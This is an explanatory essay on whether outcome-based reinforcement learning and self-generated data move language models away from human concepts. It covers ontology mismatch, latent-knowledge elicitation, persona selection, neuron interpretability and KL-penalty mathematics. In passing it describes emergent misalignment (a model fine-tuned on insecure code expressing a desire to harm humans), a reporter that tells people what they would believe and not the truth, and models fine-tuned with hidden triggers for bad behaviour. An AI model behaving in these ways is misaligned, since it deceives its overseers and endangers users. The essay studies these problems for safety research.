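# Whether reinforcement learning and self-generated data move AI systems away from human concepts

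## What it means for an AI to have human or non-human concepts

The ontology of an AI system is the set of concepts it uses to describe and predict the world. The same thing can be described in several ontologies. A physicist can describe a litre of air in a sealed flask with two numbers, its temperature and pressure (say, 20°C and one atmosphere), or can list the position and velocity of every molecule, which takes more than 10²³ numbers. Both descriptions are correct, but they share almost no vocabulary. Temperature is not a property of any single molecule, and you can't work out where a molecule is from the temperature and pressure of the air.

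This matters for AI because people give instructions in their own concepts. Suppose someone tells a machine to keep the flask at 20 degrees, and the machine represents only molecules. For air in equilibrium, temperature is proportional to the average energy of the molecules' random motion, so the machine can translate the instruction into holding that average steady. But a machine that controls molecules could also leave half of them nearly motionless and give the other half twice the usual energy. The average would be right, but the flask would have no single temperature, and the instruction would neither clearly permit nor clearly forbid the arrangement. This is a small example of an ontology mismatch, where the system's concepts do not match human ones, so a human idea has no clear counterpart inside the system.

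de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems*, used nearly the same example. An agent that believes in classical physics has the goal of maintaining some temperature, which it works out from the movement of atoms. Its designers then replace its physics with quantum mechanics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the goal now refers to something the new model may not contain. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis and proposed a repair: search for a probabilistic map between the new states and the old ones that lets each model simulate the other as closely as possible, then value each new state by the old states it maps to. In the one worked test, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor with four positions and learns that there are really five. The search matched the new right end to the old one and split the middle position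 about evenly between two old positions, so the goal survived. That is an easy case, since the two corridors have nearly the same structure, and de Blanc described the method as ad hoc and too costly for large ontologies.

Some concepts are certain to survive translation. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, considered two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, while each explains the connection between the parts with hidden variables of its own. The first agent can be sure that its variable Λ is a function of the other agent's variables, whatever those are, exactly when Λ meets two conditions:

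- Mediation: given Λ, the two parts are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so the remaining uncertainty H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) is zero, or close to it.

Temperature passes this test because two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium give the same reading, and once the temperature is fixed, the detailed state of one chunk carries almost no information about the other. The second agent's variables account for everything the chunks have in common, including temperature, so they must determine it. Conversely, the second agent may use X₁ alone or X₂ alone as its hidden variable, so its variables are not guaranteed to determine a Λ that cannot be recovered from each part alone.

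An AI that predicts gases as well as people do, and whose variables explain how the parts of a gas are related, therefore represents temperature in some form. The theorem doesn't limit how complicated that form can be or show how to find it. It also applies only to concepts that meet the two conditions, which are much easier to check for temperature than for fairness.

### The problem for systems that learn their own concepts

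*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the worry for systems that learn their concepts in training, without an ontology written by a programmer. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A learned predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and the system carries out a plan whose forecast looks good to people. Some plans swap the diamond for a convincing fake. The forecast video for these plans looks fine, even though the predictor must have represented the swap somewhere to get the video right.

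The natural remedy is to train an extra component, a "reporter", to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room, using cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. But two different reporters would score equally well on these cases. One, the direct translator, reads the answer off the predictor's own variables. If the predictor stores what occupies each point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video would fool the person, which is when a truthful answer matters most. Which reporter training finds depends partly on how far the predictor's concepts are from human ones. As that distance grows, direct translation can become more complicated without any obvious limit, while simulating a human stays as complicated as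 before. Training that favours simple solutions may then produce the human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues thought simple mismatches, such as an AI that reasons about atoms where people reason about solid objects, were useful illustrations but not very likely. They worried far more about cases where the machine's concepts are neither finer nor coarser versions of ours and people lack the language to discuss them. In a footnote, they describe a worse case, in which a model could keep a familiar concept's name but change its meaning, and people might not notice. They also granted that language models may well think mostly in human concepts.

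Their argument is a worst-case one. It requires a method that works for every predictor training could produce, so one coherent story about a predictor with strange concepts is enough to defeat a proposal, however improbable the story. A typical-case argument is about how the systems people actually build will probably turn out. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, an essay on when each is appropriate, compares worst-case thinking to the practice of cryptographers, who assume an eavesdropper on every message because a scheme that survives that assumption also survives milder ones. But the essay warns against reasoning this way about what training yields. Training does not select for bad models as an adversary would, so "what matters is how common they are, not whether they exist at all". Experiments on present models sample what training yields, and finding human-like concepts in a hundred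 models makes it more likely that the next one, built the same way, will have them too. This evidence bears only on the typical case, because a worst-case argument needs just one conceivable exception.

### The stages of training

Large language models, the systems behind current chatbots and coding agents, go through several kinds of training.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The procedure then adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the token that actually came next more probable. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes the resulting representations as an estimate of the whole system of language. Researchers call the trained model a base model. Because people wrote most of the text, pretraining is also the main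 influence that should keep a model's concepts close to human ones.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers keep training the model to predict the next token, but on a much smaller set of examples, typically requests paired with good answers. A base model may continue a question with more questions, and fine-tuning trains it to answer instead.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers. A scoring procedure grades them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the grades reflect which answers people prefer. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the grade depends only on whether the final result is correct, such as whether a maths answer matches the known solution or a program passes its tests. Models usually write out a chain of thought, the working that leads up to the answer, but a pure outcome reward does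 not depend on it. Unlike pretraining, which strengthens whatever helps to predict what a person would write next, an outcome reward strengthens whatever tends to come before a correct result, whether or not a person would have thought of it. However, developers often add a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

Developers can also train systems without human examples. In self-play, a system improves by competing with copies of itself or by setting them tasks. With self-generated data, developers pretrain or fine-tune a model on text that it or other models produced.

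### Tools for looking inside a network

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A feature is a direction in that space that tends to stand for one thing, such as French text or a doubtful claim. The further the activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

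A probe tests for a concept that the researcher has picked in advance, so it cannot find one that nobody thought to look for. The researcher collects activations from, say, a thousand true sentences and a thousand false ones, trains a small classifier to separate them, and tests it on new sentences. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model's behaviour depends on it.

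Sparse autoencoders partly avoid the need to pick a concept first. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on. It approximates each activation list x as a weighted sum, x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …, and is trained to keep nearly all the weights f at zero. Researchers then look at the passages where a given weight is large and try to name what those passages have in common.

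Using human words to name what an AI represents can mislead. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) discuss the "sentiment neuron", researchers' name for a single unit in an OpenAI network that correlated reasonably well with whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt et al. suggest a new word for what the unit tracks, because the familiar label hides any differences from sentiment as people understand it.

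A crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder to two or more models, such as a base model and the same model after reinforcement learning. It uses one set of weights for all the models but gives each feature a separate direction in each model. If a feature's direction has a substantial length in both the base model and the trained model, they share the feature. If the length is close to zero in the base model, later training may have added the feature, and if it is close to zero in the trained model, training may have removed it.

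To find out whether a feature affects behaviour, researchers have to strengthen or delete its direction while the model is running and check whether the output changes.

### Three kinds of drift

"The model's concepts have changed" can mean different things. For example, developers might train a model to schedule repairs for a city's bridges, first on engineers' reports and then by rewarding it for every month without a failed inspection.

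Word drift is a change in the form or meaning of the terms in the model's written reasoning. The model might start writing "grey span" where the engineers wrote "corroded beam", while its internal representation of corrosion stays the same. A reader would not understand the new term, but a probe for corrosion would work as well as before.

Drift of features is a change in the model's internal representations. The model might come to group bridges by a combination of age, traffic and river level that matches no engineering category, even if its written reports still sound like an engineer's.

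Drift of use is harder to spot because the model still represents the human concept, but that concept no longer determines its behaviour. A probe might detect "unsafe" in the activations as accurately as before, while the model's schedule depends on a related concept, "likely to fail inspection". The two concepts usually agree, but they differ for a dangerous bridge that has no inspection due.

New concepts can add to the old ones or replace them. If they add to them, the bridge model gains a feature for a vibration pattern that comes before cracking and that no engineer has described, and it keeps its concepts of corrosion and overload. If they replace them, the model loses corrosion and overload and keeps only a single blended score, so nothing inside it corresponds to the question "Is this beam corroded?" Hewitt and colleagues draw human and machine concepts as two overlapping regions.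 In their picture, addition enlarges the machine-only part, and replacement shrinks the overlap. They expect that even concepts in the overlap would differ between people and machines on close inspection, though they assume this difference and do not measure it.

More capable AI systems may invent new concepts for theory and specialised tasks while still picking out dogs and tables much as people do. This conjecture is based on the history of human thought. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on the ontologies of future systems, points out that people have replaced their fundamental physics since the ancient Greeks but kept roughly the same concept of a dog. The essay also allows for a worse outcome, in which a system stops treating human beings as a real category and safety rules about them no longer apply to anything it recognises.

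The kinds of drift also carry different risks. When only the words drift, people find it harder to supervise the model, but the model can still interpret instructions as it did before. Addition leaves the human concepts available, so a person can still ask about corrosion and get an answer based on that concept. Replacement removes the human concept, while drift of use leaves it in place but without its influence on what the model does. The question is which of these changes each form of training produces, and how much of each.

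## Why training on human text should give a model human concepts

A language model trained on human text should learn human concepts, because people used those concepts to write the text and representing them helps the model predict it. Suppose a man in a story finds a wallet, keeps the money and tells a friend that the wallet was empty. The friend's reply depends on whether she knows he is lying. A model that represents lying in some form will predict her reply better than one that only tracks which words tend to follow which. Pretraining includes an enormous number of such passages, so the model already has many human concepts by the time developers start rewarding correct answers or good manners. Reusing these concepts should take less change to the model's weights than building others from nothing.

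The argument could fail if a model predicts people's words without using their concepts, or if it learns those concepts but stops relying on them during heavy later training.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, made the argument in late 2025 in the eighth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He was answering *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that compares AI training to natural selection. Evolution selected humans for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how many copies of their genes they and their relatives pass on. But until recently no human had a concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not make people want it directly. AI developers are in a better position because a model has to learn what people mean by "honesty" or "harmlessness" early in its development,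 which makes these concepts available when later training shapes its motives.

Carlsmith claimed only that training on human text makes human concepts more likely to structure an AI's motives, since a system can know what honesty is without caring about it. He also pointed out that simple training methods have produced assistants whose good behaviour carries over fairly well to unfamiliar situations. If human concepts mark real divisions in nature, other learners should find them too. Separately trained networks also tend to converge on similar representations, which is another reason for optimism that doesn't depend on human text. Carlsmith still thought it quite plausible that the motives of current systems would look alien if we understood them properly, though he argued that alien motives need not be unsafe.

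### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, gave a more specific account of how later training uses the concepts a model learns in pretraining. They propose that it mostly selects and refines one of the characters, or personas, that the base model can simulate. This persona, the Assistant, then answers users' questions. To predict text by and about many different people, a base model has to represent what each of them knows and wants. In one of their examples, a Claude base model continues a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. The model writes that David gives her a lukewarm reference, which makes sense only if something in the model keeps track of David's ambition and Linda's ignorance of it.

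On this account, each training example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer. This helps explain a strange result called emergent misalignment. Researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm humans in conversations unrelated to code. Someone who slips security holes into other people's programs is probably malicious, so the training made a malicious Assistant more likely. When the researchers changed the prompts to ask for insecure code, training on the same code no longer had this effect. The model had generalised according to the human concept of malice, which is hard to explain if that concept played no part in its behaviour.

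Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on that model after further training. Wang and colleagues, cited by Marks and colleagues, found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o that can increase or decrease emergent misalignment, and the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Minder and colleagues found that features that exist only after later training made up less than 1% of the total. These features tend to concern refusals, false information, questions about the model's emotions and the markers that separate the turns of a chat. By that count, later training adds little, but the number of features is a poor measure of their influence, since a single refusal feature can determine whether the model answers.

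Later training does more than pick a character. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who is about to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the model will do a simple probability exercise, and if it lands tails, the model will write a script for poisoning a city's water supply. When asked to continue the user's message, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had affected a prediction about what somebody else would report. The preference itself isn't alien, but the trained model is no longer just predicting human text.

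How long the account will hold depends on how much later training can teach from scratch, and the evidence on that is mixed. Guo and colleagues found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining text, which suggests that later training mainly draws out existing abilities. Donoway and colleagues found that small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seem to gain abilities that the base models lacked. Marks and colleagues expect much larger amounts of later training to make models less like their base models. They also suggest that personas may stop being useful for tasks outside human experience, such as working directly with genomic data or industrial sensors. They had not noticed the account weakening during 2025, when later training grew substantially, but they did not measure this.

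### Readable neurons

If pretraining gives a model human concepts, people should be able to recognise some of them inside it. For years, though, individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. A neuron is a small unit that outputs a single number, and one neuron in an image-recognition network responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts. Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders largely to separate these concepts.

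Nick Cammarata helped discover some of the original evidence for superposition and now thinks he misread it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), written at the interpretability company Goodfire, he treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He estimated that roughly 90% of these poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, while 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons. He attributes the difference to better tools and better-designed models.

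Cammarata argues that many neurons that seem to mix concepts make sense once you know how they developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think it combined unrelated things. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron simply responds to a V shape found in both.

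Anthropic researchers reached a similar conclusion by studying what neurons contribute to a model's output. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the model's running representation of the text. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that is active for both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases the researchers sampled. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

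Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether short descriptions of neurons are accurate in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion piece to Cammarata's essay. AI agents ran experiments on neurons in a newer Qwen model and described them in plain language. Given only a description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the recoverable damage from deleting the neuron.

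These results are better evidence that neurons have a single job than that the job matches a human concept. Predicting that the next word is "John" is a single job and easy to describe, but people have no concept of things that come before "John". Counting a neuron's jobs also takes human judgement. Cammarata's Titanic neuron responds weakly to other sea voyages and to steam engines, which he treats as offshoots of one main job, but a stricter rater could call them separate jobs. He acknowledges that his 90% figure depends on such choices and on how many weak activations to include, and offers it only as a rough guide. Tigges and colleagues make the same point about what counts as a single concept, and add that some neurons really do have several meanings.

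As with the "sentiment neuron", a familiar label can hide differences from the human concept, even when a language model writes the label. Tigges and colleagues found a Colorado neuron with a rare second role involving tornadoes. The label "Colorado" would do well in a test against random text even if nobody had noticed the tornadoes, because random text seldom mentions either. The simulation is a harder test, and it does not undo 27% of the damage. Differences between the neuron's category and the human one could explain some of that gap, but so could vague descriptions.

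Working only from descriptions of neurons, a model wrote passages that made those neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. That would be surprising if the labels fitted only by accident, so labelling can't fully explain the match between neurons and human concepts. The human words evidently capture much of what these neurons respond to, even if not its exact boundaries.

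Other researchers doubt how much follows from this. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thought researchers understood less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objects that the findings depend on which text researchers test on, whereas a main purpose of interpretability is to predict what models will do in new situations. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. So even if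 every neuron is readable, a full account of how a large model chose one word may be too long for anyone to follow.

The finding most relevant to drift comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which studied several models fine-tuned to have particular flaws, such as a hidden trigger for bad behaviour or emergent misalignment. It compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model and found that fine-tuning had reused functions the neurons acquired in pretraining. The anchoring argument predicts this, but planting one behaviour requires much less change to a network than a long course of reinforcement learning.

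All this evidence may also look too favourable. Marks and colleagues warn that representations carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those that later training builds from scratch. If so, researchers will mostly find the inherited ones and underestimate how much is new.

### Predicting people without thinking as they do

A model could predict human words very well even if it represented the world in a completely different way from us. Similarly, an astronomer can learn to predict which days an astrologer will call unlucky without using the idea of luck to plan her own week.

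Yudkowsky expects a large gap of this kind. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) guessed that most of their disagreement about AI risk comes from a single difference in belief, most likely about the natural abstraction hypothesis. This hypothesis holds roughly that the structure of the world leads different minds to similar concepts. The theorem about temperature in the previous section comes from the same line of research. If the hypothesis fails badly, a faithful translation of "human" or "do what I mean" into the AI's concepts might be too long to fit inside the system. An AI that wanted to keep humans around would then preserve whatever met its own definition of humans, and it might replace us with something that met the definition but needed fewer resources. Wentworth thinks a 99% chance of doom would be reasonable in that case. He put the chance that Yudkowsky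 is basically right on this point at about 10–20%.

Yudkowsky's reply was less sweeping than the view Wentworth had attributed to him. He wouldn't be surprised to find recognisable thoughts about electrons in an AI, because electrons are part of the environment it has to predict. He expects more divergence in concepts about what one can do with things, and most of all in "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own make-up. For example, whether something is easy to understand depends on who is trying to understand it. An AI with nothing like human effort might sort problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them and have no general concept of ease. Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective, along with corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. He also suspected that more of the disagreement was about whether machine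 learning can aim a system at a chosen goal at all. Wentworth doubted that this explained the disagreement, because he doesn't expect ordinary training to aim a system reliably either.

One commenter answered that values may be reflective for the people who hold them, but they are also facts about the environment for any system that has to predict those people. Treating people as if they pursue goals is an efficient way to predict what they will do, so a good predictor should represent those goals fairly explicitly. This argument is especially strong for language models, which have to make such predictions all the time. But the commenter saw little reason to expect the system to adopt the values it had learned to predict. Another commenter argued that an AI whose concepts had nothing in common with ours could not understand our books or equations, and would have to rediscover science by slow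 experiment. This is a reason to doubt a complete mismatch, but according to Yudkowsky's reply, an AI could still understand our physics and lack our values.

Commenters on Wentworth's post discussed what happens when there is no human left to predict. One thought that an AI told to run a company in a way people would accept could work out what people mean by "company" and "accept", since it could predict their answers if someone asked them. Another imagined a machine that models the world as quantum fields and learns to match a philosopher's judgements. It might predict the sound waves in the part of the room where he speaks, or the contents of the computer memory that stores his works. While he is in the room or the memory still holds his works, this predicts his judgements as accurately as a model of his beliefs would. Once he leaves or someone reuses the memory, the same calculation describes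 empty air or unrelated data. The machine then has only its own concepts for working out what he would have approved, with no judgement from him to correct it.

The first reply was that training would test such a machine on working out people's opinions from its physics, and so give it constant practice. Developers also hold back some data to check whether a model has learned the right thing, and a company would have a financial reason to fix a product that failed on new data. The proposer of the example answered that the held-back data would come from the same source, the same philosopher in the same room, so a machine that had learned to track the air would pass. In the cases that matter most, the philosopher never makes a judgement, so nobody can check the machine's guesses against it. The critic then suggested that the real problem was a near-omniscient model, which could arise with or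 without alien concepts. He also thought it should be possible to keep someone present.

The participants accepted that nobody could simulate a room at the level of quantum fields. A real model has limited computing power and must summarise, and a person's beliefs predict what he will say far more compactly than the state of the air around him does. The proposer granted that a model with more ordinary concepts could learn the philosopher's actual beliefs, and that the outcome depends on what kinds of solution training favours. A language model seems likely to learn such concepts, because it learns from a vast number of writers in different circumstances and so has no single room to track by mistake.

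Taking humans out of training matters more under outcome-based reinforcement learning, where the model no longer has to match anything a person wrote. This creates a risk of drift of use, in which the model can still accurately predict what people would approve of but learns to act without using that prediction.

### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher who later co-wrote the account of persona selection, conjectured a curve relating how capable a model is to how well people can understand it. Evan Hubinger described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), warning that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's views. According to the conjecture, very simple models are easy to understand. Weak neural networks are harder, because they have only confused versions of useful concepts. As networks improve, their concepts become clearer and more like ours. Once they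 surpass human ability, they find better concepts that we don't have, and people understand them less and less.

Human text could help a model along the rising part of the curve because it contains many concepts that people have already worked out. It helps much less beyond the peak, where the useful concepts are ones nobody has written about.

At least some of the confusion that Olah attributes to weak models in the early part of his curve came from poor design and weak tools. Cammarata returned to InceptionV1, the image network in which researchers had found the cat-and-car neuron and almost no readable neurons in the last layer. When the network's design was improved, with no change to its size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and could broadly read all of them. The smaller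 networks had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several.

These networks can't show whether the curve turns down at the far end, because they were trained to sort pictures into categories that people had chosen. A fairer test needs training that keeps rewarding a system for improving after it has passed human performance. If Olah was right, the features added by such training should be harder to name than the ones the system already had, even with good tools, and they should become more numerous as training continues. Outcome-based reinforcement learning can provide such training wherever a computer can check answers that no person knows how to reach.

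## How rewarding outcomes changes a model, and what holds it near its starting point

The usual algorithm for outcome-based reinforcement learning on maths problems is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One training step goes like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question. DeepSeek used 64.
2. A scoring procedure gives each answer a reward r. DeepSeek used a second neural network for this, but many later recipes have a program compare the final answer with the known solution.
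3. The algorithm works out each answer's advantage, A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the weights to make every token in answers with a positive advantage more probable, and every token in answers with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct answer is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem.

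In *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied recipe from ByteDance and several universities, the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known one and −1 if it doesn't, with a deduction for answers that run too long. The answers are all integers so that they are easy to check. The reward doesn't depend on which concepts the model uses or whether its working is readable, so a page of private symbols that reaches the right answer scores the same as a textbook argument of similar length. Strange methods don't earn more reward either, unless they succeed more often. Some developers add a separate reward for keeping to one language.

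### The price of moving away

Developers can discourage large changes with a KL penalty. The trained model then maximises

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · D(π ‖ π₀)

where:

- y is a complete answer, and r(y) is its reward.
- π(y) is the probability that the model being trained writes y, and π₀(y) is the probability that the reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning, writes it.
- E[r(y)] is the average reward over answers that the trained model writes.
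- D(π ‖ π₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over those same answers. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the trained model favours answers that the reference model rarely gives.
- β is the price of each unit of divergence.

The best possible model under this objective has a simple form:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

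Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read this formula as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The starting model is the prior, the factor exp(r(y)/β) acts as the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. Without the penalty, the model that maximizes expected reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or splits it among several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues pointed out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

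An invented example shows how strongly the result depends on β. Suppose a model can write a certain kind of program by ordinary human reasoning, by a compressed shorthand, or by a method no person would recognise. The reward is the share of tests the program passes, which for simplicity depends only on the method.

| Method | Starting share | Reward | Share at β = 0.1 | Share at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
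| Ordinary human reasoning | 90% | 0.5 | 71% | 9% |
| Shorthand | 9.9% | 0.6 | 21% | 8% |
| Alien method | 0.1% | 0.95 | 7% | 83% |

At β = 0.1, each method's new share is proportional to its starting share times exp(r/0.1). That factor is about 148 for ordinary reasoning, 403 for the shorthand and 13,360 for the alien method. The products are 133.6, 39.9 and 13.4, and dividing each by their sum gives shares of 71%, 21% and 7%. The alien method's share relative to ordinary reasoning has grown by a factor of 90. Halving β squares that factor, to about 8,100, which outweighs the alien method's 900-to-1 starting disadvantage. The two methods have equal shares at a β of about 0.066, so a modest change in β can change which of the two the model uses more.

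The penalty also does little to discourage rare methods. Switching entirely to a method with starting share p incurs a penalty of β · ln(1/p), so the penalty for a method that started at one in a million is only twice that for one that started at one in a thousand. For the alien method, the switch would raise the average reward by 0.44, which is less than the penalty of 0.69 at β = 0.1 but more than the penalty of 0.35 at β = 0.05. DeepSeek set β to 0.04, but that figure can't be compared directly with the example because GRPO rescales its rewards.

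The penalty applies only to outputs. Two networks with identical output probabilities have a divergence of zero, however differently they represent the world internally. Conversely, a model that starts opening every answer with the same word has a large divergence, even if its concepts haven't changed. A low divergence therefore limits how much a model's answers can drift, but researchers have to look inside the network to learn about its features.

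Many recipes now leave the penalty out. *DAPO* drops it on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of thought can move far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction isn't needed. *AgentMath* (2025) follows *DAPO* to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits the penalty. This may matter less than it seems. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of safety strategies for models that predict text, an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance, though that requires someone to stop it.

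Other developers keep the penalty but change the reference model it is measured from. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a study of prolonged training, long runs sometimes stalled or suddenly got worse while the divergence rose sharply. The remedy was to replace the reference with a more recent version of the model and continue training. According to the formula, if each phase of training reaches its optimum, two phases at β = 0.1 multiply the starting shares by exp(r/0.1) twice, which is the same as one phase at β = 0.05. In the example, a single reset would raise the alien method's share from 7% to 83%, even though β would stay at 0.1 throughout.

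### Learning from its own answers

The formula describes where training would end up if it could find every good answer. In practice, a model learns only from the answers it writes. If all the answers in a group are wrong, their scores all equal the group average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The same is true if they are all right, so *DAPO* discards both kinds of group and samples more questions. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), standard training struggles to get past the starting model's limits because the problems that most require a new way of reasoning provide no signal.

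Sampling more answers lets training pick up rarer methods. DeepSeek trained on about 144,000 questions with 64 answers each, or about 9.2 million answers in one pass. A method used in one answer in a thousand would appear about 9,000 times, while one used in one answer in a billion would probably never appear. The result therefore depends heavily on what the model can already do. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a small model at various points during its pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on school maths problems from about 2% to about 18%. The best predictor of whether the training would work was how often the model succeeded when given several attempts.

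Most versions of GRPO also limit how much a token's probability can change in one step. With the common setting of 20%, a token at 1% can rise to about 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise all the way to 100%. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 28% so that unlikely tokens can grow faster. Even the 20% limit slows the total change without capping it, because each step is measured from the latest version of the model rather than the original. A token that rose by the full 20% each time would go from 1% to over 90% in 25 steps.

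Reinforcement learning itself also tends to keep a model near its starting point. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same tasks. They trained a small Qwen model on maths, science questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning used a right-or-wrong reward with no KL penalty. Both methods made the models better at the new task, but supervised fine-tuning made them worse at unrelated tests of general knowledge, common sense and programming, while reinforcement learning left those scores almost unchanged.

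To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy version. A small network was shown a handwritten digit and had to answer with any odd digit if it was odd, or any even digit if it was even, so each image had several correct answers. How much the network forgot of another task, recognising clothes, depended almost entirely on its KL divergence from the original network on the new task (R² = 0.96). Changes in its weights or activations predicted forgetting much less well. In the language models, the relationship with KL divergence was looser (R² = 0.71). Further tests showed that the protection comes from training on the model's own outputs rather than from learning from mistakes. Training only on the model's own correct answers worked about as well as GRPO, while a method that learned from mistakes, as GRPO does, but used answers written by others did as badly as ordinary fine-tuning.

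They also proved a version of this result for right-or-wrong rewards. Under simplifying assumptions about which output distributions a model can represent, training converges to the always-correct model that diverges least from the starting one. Roughly, training removes wrong answers and leaves the correct ones in their original proportions. If human reasoning and an alien method both always solved a problem, and the model started out using human reasoning 900 times as often, it would still do so after training.

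This helps only as long as the human method works as well as the alternative. Suppose the rewards in the earlier example are instead each method's chance of being right, and the model can't tell in advance which attempts will succeed. After one round of training on only the correct answers, ordinary reasoning falls only from 90% to 88%, and the alien method is still at 0.2%. But the new model still makes mistakes, so training continues. After eleven rounds, the alien method is the most common of the three, at about 42%, even though the model has trained only on its own answers.

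The experiments are still evidence against replacement, because a model that had lost its ordinary concepts would probably do worse on tests of common sense and general knowledge, and these models didn't. Drift of use is harder to rule out with such tests. Shenfeld and colleagues also didn't know whether the relationship would hold for the largest models.

### How much of the network changes

Comparing weights seems to give more direct evidence that a model stays near its starting point. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5–96% of the weights had not changed. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a base model for more than 8,000 steps, 86% were unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged. When the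 researchers repeated a training run but updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got almost the same model.

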